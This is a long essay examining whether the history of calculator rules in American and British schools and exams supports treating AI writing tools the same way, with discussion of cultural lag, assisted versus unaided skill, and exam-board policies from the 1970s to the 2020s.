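# Calculators in the classroom as a precedent for rules on AI writing tools

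## What the comparison with calculators claims

The calculator precedent is the argument that schools, universities and scholarly journals should treat AI writing tools the way schools came to treat pocket calculators, or that they will end up doing so whatever they decide today. In its supporters' account, cheap calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and teachers worried that students would forget how to do arithmetic and warned them that they would not always have a calculator in their pocket. Schools then allowed calculators, changed their tests and went on teaching mathematics. On this view, a ban on ChatGPT in essays will also be temporary.

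### Four steps of AI writing assistance

A large language model (or language model) is an AI system that writes and edits prose on request. Developers train it on a very large body of text, where it learns which words tend to follow others. Given a passage, the model computes a likely next word, adds it, and repeats this with the longer passage until the reply is complete. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let people use such a model through a free chat window.

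A few months before that release, Sharples (2022), in *Automated Essay Writing*, compared GPT-3, the model family behind ChatGPT, to a far more capable version of the word completion on a phone. Sharples, who studies educational technology, typed in half a sentence about "learning styles" and got back a short student essay with a heading, a research finding and a reference. The prose was tidy, but the reference was fake, and Sharples could find no such study. Later systems can search the web for real sources before they answer, but their basic operation is still to produce likely wording.

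AI writing assistance includes correcting a writer's text, rephrasing it, drafting from the writer's notes, and writing the whole text. A student with an essay due on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes could write it herself and have the model correct the spelling and grammar. She could ask it to make a clumsy paragraph clearer, or give it a page of notes, with her claims and evidence in order, and let it draft the sentences. She could also paste in the essay question and submit whatever comes back. Her share of the work shrinks with each of these uses, though not evenly. When the model drafts from her notes, she stops composing sentences, and when it writes the whole essay, she may never have formed a view of Hobbes. Anyone who argues from the calculator has to say which of these uses the argument covers, but many people who make the comparison leave this out.

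### How the comparison entered the debate

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. Sharples had already grouped essay generators with pocket calculators, mobile phones and translation software as tools that students took up to make their lives easier. Sharples wrote that teachers and institutions respond in "a predictable sequence of ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate".

Within days of ChatGPT's release, the technology analyst Ben Thompson rejected the comparison with calculators, which he called "the obvious analogy" for what the program meant for homework. He argued that a calculator gives the right answer every time and a language model does not. Gruber (2022) quoted Thompson's Stratechery essay, *AI Homework*, on his weblog on 5 December 2022.

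Others were more favorable to the comparison in January 2023. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, told Bloomberg that "ChatGPT will be the calculator for writing", meaning that it would improve people's thinking and writing without replacing them. *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy* (Romero, 2023), a critical post of 27 January, quotes the remark and describes the metaphor as already circulating on social media. It also quotes Kelly Gibson, a high school teacher who wanted chatbots to become like calculators for writing and admitted to not yet knowing how to do it well.

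The most quoted version of the comparison came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), the interviewer mentioned that New York City's public schools had just restricted access to ChatGPT and asked what Altman would tell worried educators. He answered that everyone would have to adapt to generated text, as people had adapted to calculators, and that this was a more extreme case with more extreme benefits. Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023) quoted him in its headline as saying "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested in math class". The headline left out the words "I imagine", which end the sentence in the transcript and show that Altman was guessing about what schools had done.

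The phrase "calculator for words" came a little later, and at first it had nothing to do with whether students should be allowed to use chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison used it on 2 April 2023, in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (Willison, 2023), to correct what he saw as the common mistake of treating a chatbot as a search engine. He advised readers to supply the facts themselves and use the model to work on the language, for example to summarize an essay, pull facts out of an article, reword a passage or find a word that hints at some meaning. He accepted a reader's point that calculators, unlike language models, give the same answer each time.

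Ten weeks later, Altman used the same words for a different purpose. On 12 June he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" and that both teaching and student evaluation would have to change, according to NDTV's *Homework Will "Never Be The Same" Says ChatGPT Founder* (2023). He gave no source for the phrase in the reported remarks. Since then, people have usually used it as Altman did, to make a claim about how institutions should respond, while keeping some of the modesty of Willison's use.

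People still make the comparison. In *Before the ChatGPT-HW debate* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist William Gasarch grouped calculators with spellcheckers, encyclopedias, Wikipedia, typing and high-level programming languages, all of which someone once expected to ruin students.

### Cultural lag

Sharples's word "belatedly" implies that accommodation should have come sooner. The American sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for this kind of delay in his book *Social Change* (1922). He separated the material side of a culture (its houses, machines and raw materials) from the customs, laws and beliefs by which people adjust to those things, which he called the adaptive culture. When the material side changes first, the customs often stay the same for years and fit the new conditions badly in the meantime.

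Forests were one of Ogburn's examples. Early American settlers had more trees than they could use and too little farmland, so cutting and burning did little harm. Population and industry then grew and the forests shrank, but the habit of cutting freely continued. Ogburn thought the country should have begun serious conservation some time after the Civil War, and he found no extensive movement for it before about 1904. He put the lag at a quarter century or more.

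His test for a lag was fairly demanding. The old custom must have suited the old conditions, it must suit the new ones less well, and some changed custom must suit them better. He warned that a proposal for reform does not by itself prove a lag, since the reform may be a poor one. He also noticed that a custom can depend on two things, and that it will be slow to change if only one of them does.

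That last observation fits the student essay rather well. The rule that students compose their own sentences depends partly on the tools available and partly on why the teacher assigns the essay. ChatGPT changed the tools, but some teachers still assign essays to find out what a student thinks. For them, the old rule may be slow to change because that purpose still supports it.

Critics have objected to the word "lag" almost from the start, because it seems to settle which side is at fault. Bannister (1988) recounts in *Sociology and Scientism* that by the 1930s fellow sociologists were questioning whether the concept was as neutral as Ogburn wanted his science to be. It still stayed popular into the 1950s. Alter (1988), in the abstract of the thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, concluded that this was because the idea let social scientists take sides on public questions while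 appearing impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, argues more harshly that the hypothesis presumes progress and that nobody could measure or refute it.

The objection that bears most directly on AI comes from *Cultural Lag*, an encyclopedia article by Adam Briggle and Carl Mitcham. It grants that two parts of a culture may change at different speeds and stop fitting together, but argues that this does not mean the slower part must catch up. People could also slow the faster part down, or steer it. When they do neither, the result is what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to match the technical means they happen to have, as Mars Hill Audio explains in introducing his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. A school that decided essays were really about editing, because machines now do the drafting, might be discovering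 a better purpose for the essay or might be adapting in reverse. The timing of its decision alone would not show which. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* makes a similar complaint, observing that scholars mostly think societies shape their technologies, while public figures talk about AI as a force to which people can only adapt.

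In 1997, the economists Brinkman and Brinkman valued the concept as a way to spot social problems early and look for remedies, though they reported the complaint that it is too general. It does seem useful for that, since customs often change later than tools, and a rule that made sense under old conditions deserves a second look. The critics reject the inference that a custom that changes later than a tool is changing too late. Under Ogburn's own test, somebody has to justify that inference by showing that the new custom would be better, which requires explaining what the custom is for.

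### The argument in premises

People usually invoke the calculator precedent in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs five premises and reaches two conclusions.

1. When calculators became cheap, schools restricted them for fear that students would lose skills.
2. Schools later allowed calculators, and changed their teaching and tests to suit.
3. Language models resemble calculators in whatever brought schools round, such as low cost, usefulness outside school and the difficulty of keeping them out.
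4. The change left students no worse off on the whole, so the early fears were mistaken.
5. Language models resemble calculators in whatever made the change harmless.

The first three premises support the prediction that schools, universities and journals will come to accept AI writing assistance. The recommendation that they should accept it also requires premises 4 and 5.

The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. Price and enforcement matter a good deal for the prediction. Sharples noted in 2022 that commercial essay mills charged up to £400 for a 20-page essay, while GPT-3 could produce an essay in seconds for about 50 US cents. Altman, in the StrictlyVC interview, expected determined students to get around any software for detecting generated text. Low prices and evasion of detection both make a ban harder to enforce, but neither has any bearing on whether students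 learn to write, which would have to be studied in the students themselves.

Altman predicted both that people would adapt to AI and that they would benefit, telling StrictlyVC, "We'll all adapt and I think be better off for it". Putting the claims together makes the benefit seem as inevitable as the adaptation, without showing that it is. Romero made much the same complaint about the comparison, that it suggests both that using ChatGPT isn't really cheating and that everyone will eventually accept it.

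It is possible to hold one conclusion without the other. Gasarch's list includes handwriting. Schools accepted typing, and by his account people have lost the ability to write in cursive, or even to print neatly. He then asks, sincerely by his own account, whether this is a problem. A forecast that schools would accept keyboards would have been right whether or not it is. Thompson is the opposite case, since he thought AI-generated text was "something completely different" from a calculator's output and still advised against banning it. He imagined homework in which the school's own software produces answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and students check them. He based his recommendation on the value of learning to verify and edit, so it doesn't depend on the calculator precedent.

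"Accept" is also vague. In *Two figures for generative AI*, Alexander recalls the calculator debates of the 1970s. By his account, which he calls oversimplified, some classes came to require graphing calculators, while teachers of younger students taught the operations first and let students use calculators for them later. The second approach is a skill-first rule, which allows a tool only after the student can do the task without it. Someone who wants AI writing tools treated "like calculators" could be asking for a skill-first rule or for free use from the first day.

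Applying the comparison to journals requires yet another argument. An editor who receives a manuscript is not training its author, so evidence that calculators did not harm pupils has little bearing on who should answer for a paper's claims.

### Performance with the tool and skill without it

The fourth premise, that students ended up no worse off, can mean two things. *Partners in Cognition*, a 1991 article by Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson, distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people can do while using it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain in their own abilities after they stop using it. The first kind is measured by assisted performance, how well someone does a task with the tool, and the second by retained skill, how well the same person later does it without the tool.

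Suppose a pupil solves 12 of 20 multiplication problems by hand and 19 with a calculator. After a year of using a calculator, the pupil solves 9 of 20 by hand. Using the calculator raised the pupil's score by 7, but unaided skill fell by 3 problems over the year.

Blaming the calculator for the drop of three would also require knowing how a similar pupil did over the same year without one. Another pupil using a calculator might instead have gone from 12 to 15, perhaps because quick answers left more time for understanding the problems. The score of 19 would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a good essay written with a language model is little evidence of whether its author could write another one alone, so Brynjolfsson's forecast that ChatGPT would improve people's writing could prove right about what they write with it but wrong about what they write without it.

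Loss of skill usually comes from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Offloading is often sensible. Whether a loss of retained skill matters depends on how often people will have to manage without the tool and whether they need the skill to use the tool well. Thompson saw an example of the second problem on the evening ChatGPT came out. His daughter was preparing to play Hobbes in a classroom trial of Napoleon, and he asked the program her question. It confidently attributed an argument for checks and balances to Hobbes and cited his work. Thompson caught the mistake because he already knew that Hobbes argued for absolute monarchy and that John Locke made the case for dividing power.

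## How schools and exam boards set rules for calculators

The first two premises of the calculator precedent are that schools restricted cheap calculators and that they later allowed them. In the United States, no single body could have made either decision for the whole country, because states and local districts run the schools, private organizations run the college entrance tests, and individual teachers decide much of what happens in their classrooms. All of them set rules for calculators at different times, and several later reversed theirs.

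### The $8 calculator and the first recommendations

Pocket calculators went on sale in Japan in 1970, and Hewlett-Packard's HP-35 followed in 1972. Early models cost hundreds of dollars, but competition among manufacturers cut the price of the cheapest to about $8 by 1976, or roughly $45 in today's money. The historian Everill (2025) writes in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* that calculators reached classrooms around then and that schools and teachers "were left to fend for themselves". An administrator in the Princeton school district said in 1976 that the danger might be schools failing to deal with the question "because the kid has them anyway".

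National advice had started a little earlier, and it favored calculators. In 1975 the National Advisory Committee on Mathematical Education suggested that students in eighth grade (aged about 13) and above should have access to them for classwork and exams, according to EdTech Magazine (2016). A Science News article estimated that year that there was one calculator for every nine Americans. The first national recommendation therefore supported calculators before most Americans owned one, contrary to the usual story in which the authorities first say no and later give in.

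In April 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main professional association in the field, called on schools to take full advantage of calculators and computers at every grade level, and to give all students access to them throughout their mathematics courses. The recommendation appeared in its *Agenda for Action*, the most prominent pro-calculator document of the period. Suydam's *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* reproduces it along with a qualification that later retellings tend to drop, which was close to a skills-first rule for young children. The council expected a significant part of teaching in the early grades to build number concepts and skills without calculators. It wanted calculators to become readily available once the burden of a long computation outweighed what a pupil would learn by doing it.

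### Ownership and classroom use around 1980

Suydam reports that by then 75% of 9-year-olds, 80% of 13-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds in a national assessment owned a calculator or had one available.

In 1979 Robert Reys and colleagues interviewed a random sample of 194 teachers in ten Missouri school districts. Of these, 84% said that children should have calculators available in school, but only 35% had used them in mathematics classes. The share who had used them was 14% in the primary grades and 62% in senior high school.

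The 85% comes from a national sample of teenagers and the 35% from teachers in Missouri, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Access was lower among Missouri children, at 68%, but that is still nearly double the share of Missouri teachers who had tried calculators in class.

The gap may have arisen because teachers didn't know how to use calculators in lessons. Formal bans don't seem to explain it. Another 42% of the Missouri teachers said they would like to use calculators. Most of the teachers who had never used them could think of only two uses, getting an answer and checking one that a pupil had worked out on paper, and they thought the first defeated the purpose of the lesson. Suydam also found that materials for teaching with calculators were still scarce.

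For decades, more classrooms in the lower grades had calculators than used them regularly. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 survey in which 58% of elementary classrooms had four-function calculators available, but only 13% used them at least once a week.

### The protest of April 1986

In arguments about ChatGPT, people often share a black-and-white photograph of teachers picketing against calculators. *History*, on the reference site Mathematical Mysteries, places the pickets in April 1986, outside the NCTM's annual conference in Washington. Rothman (1986), in *Math*, a report for Education Week that same month, describes the demonstration and quotes a slogan from the signs, "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". *No ChatGPT Until High School*, from the newsletter OpenEd, dates the photograph to 1969, which cannot be right because pocket calculators did not go on sale until 1970.

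John Saxon, a textbook publisher from Oklahoma, led a small group of teachers who objected to the council's endorsement of pocket calculators, which they said could weaken mathematics education for young students. Saxon had a commercial stake in the argument because he sold a line of traditional mathematics books. *Math's Angry Man* (Hill, 1993), a later profile, describes him as a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel with a back-to-basics philosophy, who said, "I've made a lot of people mad as hell".

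The council went ahead, and at the same meeting it adopted a policy statement recommending that schools build calculators into mathematics programs "at all levels" and spend the time saved on understanding, reasoning and problem-solving.

The teachers in the photograph were picketing in 1986, when calculators had been cheap for ten years. They were arguing with their profession's main association, which had recommended calculators since 1980. With the wrong date, the photograph seems to show teachers rejecting calculators before anyone had tried them in a school. The picketers' demand was also narrower than a ban. One sign read "Turn off until upper grades", and Saxon later complained to the Los Angeles Times (*Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*) about children who got a calculator "too early" and took it for "a magic box".

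The picture is not evidence of a mass movement. Rothman gave the protest two short paragraphs near the end of an article about other things. He used it to illustrate a remark by Max Sobel, a former president of the council, who had told the conference that he did not expect technology to change the curriculum very rapidly. The Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* supports this view. It reports that few mathematics teachers in Kansas regularly used calculators as learning tools that September, and that none in the Lawrence school district did.

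### Connecticut, Chicago and the state school chiefs

Connecticut moved from recommending calculators to requiring them in 1986, when it became the first state to require them on a standardized test, EdTech Magazine notes. Its education department gave them to eighth graders for the test. Chicago followed with a program to give pupils calculators, which they could also take home. Education Week (1987) reported that this was the first such effort by a large metropolitan district and that Connecticut's was the only other systematic one. A Chicago official explained that "you cannot assume that every child has a calculator unless you provide it".

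Other states hesitated. In November 1988 the NCTM asked the Council of Chief State School Officers, whose members run the states' education departments, to endorse its position that all students should be able to use calculators in class and in the related exams. The request set off the longest debate of the chiefs' annual meeting, according to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988). Dean Evans of Indiana wanted schools to do better at drills. Thomas McNeel of West Virginia suggested that students master basic computation before using calculators, and Ruth Randall of Minnesota answered that mathematics experts and teachers thought calculators acceptable.

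The chiefs adopted wording from Charlie Williams of South Carolina, which backed the NCTM's policy and added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills". They did not say how schools should ensure this, so superintendents on either side of the debate could carry on much as before.

### Calculators enter the examinations

Exam rules have more force. Gary Martin, a professor of mathematics education at Auburn University, told The Hechinger Report that barring calculators from a test in effect keeps them out of lessons too, because teachers teach to the test.

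Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, were among the earlier American examiners to allow calculators. According to End's *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams*, the Casualty Actuarial Society first allowed them in 1982 on Parts 5 to 10 of its exams, then on Part 4 in 1983 and Parts 1 to 3 in 1984. The calculators had to be portable, battery-powered and non-programmable.

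From then on, the society mostly revised its rules on which calculators to permit. In 1984 it banned distracting noises from calculators. In 1988 it barred calculators with built-in functions for annuities (streams of regular payments, which actuaries have to value), and in 1992 it lifted that restriction. In 1995 it accepted only one official model. By 2001 candidates with a certain Texas Instruments calculator had to show the proctor a screen reading "MEM CLEARED". In 2018 the society barred calculators from its first computer-based exam because candidates had a spreadsheet to use instead.

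Calculator rules for high school calculus were less consistent. The College Board, which owns the SAT, also runs the Advanced Placement (AP) program, in which high school students take college-level courses and exams. It allowed scientific calculators, which handle functions such as sines and logarithms, on the AP Calculus exam in 1983 and 1984, then banned them until 1993. This account comes from Ransom's *Some History of the AP Calculus Curriculum and Exam 1969-2022*, which draws on the experience of a long-serving exam reader.

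During the gap, the board and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops its tests, gathered evidence. Kupin and Whittington (1988), in *A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers*, polled college mathematics teachers to help ETS decide whether to allow calculators on standardized tests. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use*, then gave trial AP Calculus exams to nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools. Students could solve the 40 questions in the first section without a calculator, and about half of the students were allowed to use one. The second section's questions required a calculator, and everyone could use one.

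Calculators substantially improved performance on only 3 of the 40 questions in the first section, so an exam board could evidently write calculus questions on which an ordinary calculator made little difference. The type of calculator was more of a problem, because students whose machines could draw graphs or take derivatives did better on both sections than students with scientific calculators. Some of that advantage may have arisen because students with the more advanced machines were stronger at calculus or had better-equipped schools. But a board that let students bring any calculator they owned would still have had to worry about the advantage.

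The College Board eventually made the more powerful graphing calculator compulsory. The first handheld model, the Casio fx-7000G, had appeared in 1985, according to Digital Promise's *The Rise* (2019). West's *Graphing Calculator Lending New Insight Into Intricacies of Math, Advocates Say* (1991) reported that people often described the device as a cross between an ordinary calculator and a microcomputer. It could plot a function on its screen, so a student could see where a curve crossed the axis before working out why.

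AP Calculus went from no calculators in 1992 to compulsory graphing calculators in 1995. The board's course description, quoted in Andrews University's *AP Calculus Requirements*, made the graphing calculator "an integral part of the course". Time reported that all 121,000 candidates had to have one, and that those without one had to sign a waiver promising not to challenge their scores on that ground. Ransom understates the change by writing that the exam "allowed" graphing calculators from 1995.

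The SAT, which far more students took, changed more slowly. In October 1990 the College Board's trustees decided to allow calculators on its mathematics section as part of an overhaul due by 1994. The Los Angeles Times article *Major Changes Adopted in SAT College Exam* mentions educators who worried that low-income students might not know how to use calculators or be able to afford even cheap ones.

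Countryman and Wilson (1991), two teachers at a Philadelphia school, argued in *Living in a Mathematical World* that compulsory calculators would be fairer than optional ones, because school districts would then have to supply them, as they supplied safe sports equipment. They had once barred calculators from some of their own classes and tests. They gave up the ban partly because it was hard to enforce when some students wore calculators on their wrists, though they said the calculator's value as a tool mattered more.

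The ACT, the other main college entrance test, began allowing calculators in the fall of 1996. Its president said that calculators would not reduce the test's ability to measure mathematical reasoning, and that their common use in American classrooms had been a factor in the decision, according to Education Week's *National News Roundup* (1996). The ACT made the change after calculators were common in classrooms, whereas Connecticut's test and the AP exam had given schools a reason to teach with them when many did not yet do so.

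### Britain's early permission and later retreat

Foxman and Duffin's *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* reports that most exam boards in England allowed calculators in at least some mathematics papers for 16-year-olds by 1978. In 1982 a government committee led by W. H. Cockcroft asked the boards to let all pupils use calculators in their exams by 1985, and asked every school to have calculators available by then. The committee expected calculators to replace logarithm tables, the printed tables that pupils had used to shorten long multiplications and divisions. Examiners who were used to these tables already accepted that candidates might need help with arithmetic.

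Allowing calculators did not lead to much use of them in Britain either. Cockcroft's committee found that many teachers resisted calculators, even in secondary schools. Ten years later, the educator John Costello wrote in "A Failed Revolution" that calculators had "made remarkably little impact on school mathematics". Foxman and Duffin take him to mean that the revolution had never happened. Surveys they reviewed suggested that primary school pupils rarely used calculators, even where the rules gave them free access.

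By 1997 the authorities had withdrawn calculators from some papers in national tests and examinations, and Foxman and Duffin saw this as a sign that official opinion was turning against calculators. In 2014 the government went further and removed them from England's national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds, which had previously included a calculator paper. Sixteen-year-olds continued to use calculators in some of their papers.

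Countries do not seem to have followed a single path. Japan, where the pocket calculator first went on sale, and South Korea both kept calculators out of classrooms until late in secondary school, although both countries had plenty of them at home and at work.

### California's reversal and the tests in two parts

California changed direction even more sharply. It had led the nation in adopting the curriculum that the NCTM recommended in 1989, which put less weight on computation and more on solving problems. More than 40 states eventually followed. In March 1997, results from a national test showed that more than half of California's fourth graders (aged about 9 or 10) were below the "basic" level. Only Mississippi did worse. Parents and conservative groups blamed the new curriculum.

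In December 1997, California's State Board of Education voted 10–0 for standards that required children to memorize their multiplication tables by third grade, and it barred calculators from all state tests. Cornwell (1997), in *Maths goes back to basics*, reports that the debate was heated despite the unanimous vote, and that the standards did not bind the state's 1,000 or so school districts. Los Angeles was still running a program in which pupils learned to multiply by drawing fruit in packing crates.

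In 2013, calculator rules for state exams varied by state and grade, according to a survey of state policies by The Hechinger Report. California, Arizona and Nevada still barred most students from using calculators, even in high school. New York and Ohio barred them only for elementary students. Kentucky, Maryland and Rhode Island, among others, had a calculator-free section.

The Common Core, a set of shared standards that most states had adopted, brought a more uniform rule. Two groups of states, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) and the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, developed tests for it. Both planned to bar calculators for most students in grades 3 to 5. From grade 6, they would divide the test into one section with a calculator and one without. PARCC allowed a basic calculator with a square root key in grades 6 and 7, and an online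 graphing calculator comparable to the popular Texas Instruments TI-84 in high school.

Carrie Piper, an adviser who worked on the PARCC tests, called the ban in the lower grades "a pretty easy" decision because pupils of that age were still building their number sense. Jennifer Barrett, a curriculum consultant in Kentucky, welcomed the ban for giving teachers "permission to spend time" on fluent calculation. Cathy Seeley of the University of Texas thought the ban was a mistake that would limit the depth of the questions. She agreed that children must be able to calculate without a device, but said this was only part of what they needed.

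A test in two parts measures unaided skill and assisted performance separately, so the examiner doesn't have to choose between them. It also encourages teachers to keep time for practice by hand, because they know part of the test will require it. Such a test would have been feasible in 1976 or 1986, and it was close to what the protesters called for in their slogans.

Universities have never settled on a common rule. In 2010 the Mathematical Association of America began a national study of Calculus I, the first college calculus course. The study drew on 502 instructors and more than 14,000 students at 213 colleges and universities, according to *Insights from the MAA National Study of College Calculus* (Bressoud, 2015). *MAA Calculus Study* (2013), published in the mathematician's column Launchings, breaks down the exam rules by type of institution. At research universities, 26% of instructors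 required some technology on exams and another 25% allowed it, which leaves nearly half who did neither. The same subtraction gives 25% at universities whose highest mathematics degree is a master's, 20% at undergraduate colleges and 12% at two-year colleges.

Many students therefore faced stricter calculator rules in college than in high school. Among students at research universities, 91% had used a graphing calculator on exams at least some of the time in their last high school mathematics class. Bressoud attributes the heavy use in high schools to the AP exam. *Advanced Placement Calculus is not College Calculus*, published in Nonpartisan Education Review, objects to the AP requirement, arguing that calculus can be taught without any technology and that many professors do not allow graphing calculators.

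### How many years each rule took

Ogburn estimated the lag in forest conservation in years. The lag for calculators can also be estimated in years, starting from 1976, the year of the $8 model.

| Decision | Year | Years after 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| US advisory committee recommends access from grade 8 | 1975 | −1 |
| Most English exam boards allow calculators in some papers at 16 | by 1978 | 2 or fewer |
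| NCTM recommends calculators at all grade levels | 1980 | 4 |
| Casualty Actuarial Society first allows them | 1982 | 6 |
| AP Calculus first allows scientific calculators | 1983 | 7 |
| Connecticut requires them on a state test | 1986 | 10 |
| State school chiefs endorse them, with a caveat | 1988 | 12 |
| AP Calculus readmits scientific calculators | 1993 | 17 |
| SAT allows them | 1994 | 18 |
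| AP Calculus requires graphing calculators | 1995 | 19 |
| ACT allows them | 1996 | 20 |

For the exams alone, the lag ranges from two years or less to 20, and it depends heavily on which event counts as the change. AP Calculus took seven years to first permit calculators, but 17 to permit them for good. Its graphing calculator rule came 19 years after the $8 calculator but only ten years after Casio made the first graphing calculator. The ten-year figure is the fairer comparison because the exam could not have required graphing calculators before they existed. The SAT's 18 years include about four between the trustees' decision and the first test under the new rule.

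Differences in who took each exam and what it tested probably explain this spread better than institutional slowness does. The College Board ran both AP Calculus and the SAT, yet it first allowed calculators in AP Calculus 11 years before it allowed them in the SAT. AP candidates were a fairly small group studying advanced mathematics, for whom arithmetic was a means to an end. The SAT had 1.75 million takers a year, some of whom might not have owned a calculator, and it tested more elementary material. The actuaries' exams fit the same pattern, since they first allowed calculators in the higher-numbered parts, and so do the Common Core tests, which bar calculators in the early grades.

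The table also leaves out rules that restricted calculators rather than allowed them. California's ban came 21 years after the $8 calculator, and England removed calculators from its tests for 11-year-olds 38 years after it. Calculators had been around for decades in both places, so these rules could not have been delayed reactions to a new machine. Officials decided that children of a certain age, or in certain tests, should work without calculators.

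The calculator's timetable is nearly useless for predicting when AI writing tools will be accepted. A lag of two to 20 years after ChatGPT's release would put acceptance between 2024 and 2042, and acceptance in one exam would be little help in predicting acceptance in the next.

### Why the TI-84 has stayed limited

Graphing calculators have partly been made to fit existing customs, although Ogburn's account suggests that customs would change to fit the technology. Texas Instruments introduced the TI-84 Plus in 2004 and has changed it little since, while phones and laptops have become far more powerful. The company still sells this calculator, with its modest abilities, to schools that still want it.

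Part of the explanation is that Texas Instruments had cultivated teachers. Everill, drawing on Keith Houston's 2023 book *Empire of the Sum*, recounts that Hewlett-Packard and Casio had reached the market first. Texas Instruments concentrated on its relations with teachers and textbook publishers, and worked with teachers to produce lesson plans and training. Teachers had been asking for this kind of help since the 1970s, including advice on when to use calculators, when not to, and how to justify either choice to parents. When the NCTM revised its standards in 2000, it left much of the decision to individual teachers, many of whom were still unsure how to make it.

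The company learned from this work that teachers did not want calculators to improve as fast as computers did, because each new capability meant rewriting lessons. The long argument over basic skills had also persuaded many teachers that a classroom machine should do only some of the work. They would have valued a machine that drew the graph and left the student to interpret it more than one that solved every problem in the textbook.

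Exam boards wanted limits on calculators to keep their exams fair. The College Board explains in its guidance for AP Calculus that its committee can write an exam for any given level of technology, but cannot make it fair when some candidates' calculators are far more powerful than others'. The ETS trial had run into this problem in 1991. The board therefore expects a calculator to do four things: plot a graph in any chosen window, find where a function equals zero, and calculate a derivative and a definite integral numerically. When writing questions, it can then assume that every candidate has these four functions and gains little from any others.

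The line between permitted and banned calculators was sometimes a bit arbitrary. The TI-92 and TI-89 could both do symbolic algebra, so they could turn x² into its derivative, 2x, instead of only computing the derivative's value at a point. Test makers generally admitted the TI-89 but barred the TI-92 because it had a typewriter-style keyboard, according to Andrews University's *Calculator Policy for the 2005–06 School Year*. A proctor can spot a keyboard much more easily than an algebra program.

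Graphing calculators' lack of internet access later became a selling point. Texas Instruments advertises its models as free of the distractions of internet-enabled devices and as acceptable on more than 60 standardized tests. *Calculating Success*, an Education Week survey report on the company's website, found that just over half of the high school teachers who used calculators said they would rather use only handhelds, while about 5% said they would rather use only online calculators. The company has an obvious interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with what Everill says about teachers' wishes.

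It also has an interest in the arrangement, which lets it keep selling old technology for about $100 to families who need it for an exam. Everill calls the result a possible case of "path-dependent inefficiency", in which early choices keep a product in use after better ones exist. She thinks the calculator's place in classrooms was never inevitable and came about because a company responded to what teachers needed during a dispute over basic skills.

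Briggle and Mitcham objected to the idea of cultural lag on the grounds that people can slow or steer a technology as well as adapt to it, and this history supports them. Schools changed their lessons and tests to make room for calculators, but they also helped keep calculators simple enough that those lessons and tests still worked. They could do this because a company was willing to build and sell the simple version.

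### The calculator inside the test

Handheld calculators now have competition from calculators built into the tests. Desmos, which makes a free online graphing calculator, signed a three-year, $460,000 contract with Smarter Balanced, which planned to use a secure version in its tests from spring 2018. The director of Smarter Balanced said the online calculator was more accessible than handhelds for blind and visually impaired students, according to Education Week's *Will Online Tools Make Texas Instruments' Graphing Calculators Obsolete?* (2017). A joint announcement also mentioned the $100 price of a handheld. California, which had barred calculators in 1997, was by then one of the 15 states using the Smarter Balanced tests, so it was about to provide calculators on screen.

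A built-in calculator lets the examiner control exactly what the tool can do and withhold it for any question. It also gives every student the same machine, although students still differ in how much they have practiced with it, as Cliff Bara, a Montana teacher, pointed out to The Hechinger Report.

The College Board has adopted Desmos as well. Every 2027 AP exam that permits or requires a calculator will have one built in, according to the College Board's *What is the calculator policy for digital AP Exams?*. The board is also tightening some of its rules on students' own calculators. Its *AP Exams Calculator Policy* bars handheld graphing calculators from the 2027 biology exam but still allows simpler ones.

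The College Board first allowed calculators on the SAT in 1994 and has changed the rule more than once since. A 2016 redesign barred them from one part of the mathematics test. The digital SAT that replaced that version allows a calculator on every mathematics question, according to a College Board policy sheet. Students can use the Desmos graphing calculator in the testing app or bring an approved calculator of their own.

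## The reasons given for restricting calculators

Teachers in the 1970s warned that people would not always have a calculator with them, but most of their other reasons for limiting calculators were better. In October 1974 *The Mathematics Teacher*, an NCTM journal, polled a sample of teachers, mathematicians and lay people on seven statements about the future of arithmetic. One respondent defended quick and accurate computation by writing, "One doesn't carry his pocket calculator around at all times." *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977), from the Mathematics Council of the Alberta Teachers' Association, reprints the poll with some of the respondents' comments.

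### The calculator in your pocket

The Scottish Central Committee on Mathematics argued in *Calculating Machines in Schools* (1977) that pupils would still have to do some simple arithmetic on their own. They could not rely on having a calculator whenever they needed one, just as they could not rely on having a dictionary whenever they were unsure of a spelling.

In the mid-1970s, most Americans did not yet own a calculator, and those who did had to keep it running. In *Calculators in the Classroom*, a magazine article from that time, Pendleton reported opponents' fear that children would be unable to count if the batteries went dead, and a worry that daily use would cost too much in batteries or electricity.

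Marvin (2023), who trained as a teacher in 1992, recalls in *I'm a Math Teacher. Graphing Calculators Taught Me a Thing or Two* that teachers could for a while discourage calculators by saying, "You're not always going to have a calculator with you!" Marvin adds "Insert iPhone here" in brackets, then tells colleagues that they cannot ban AI either.

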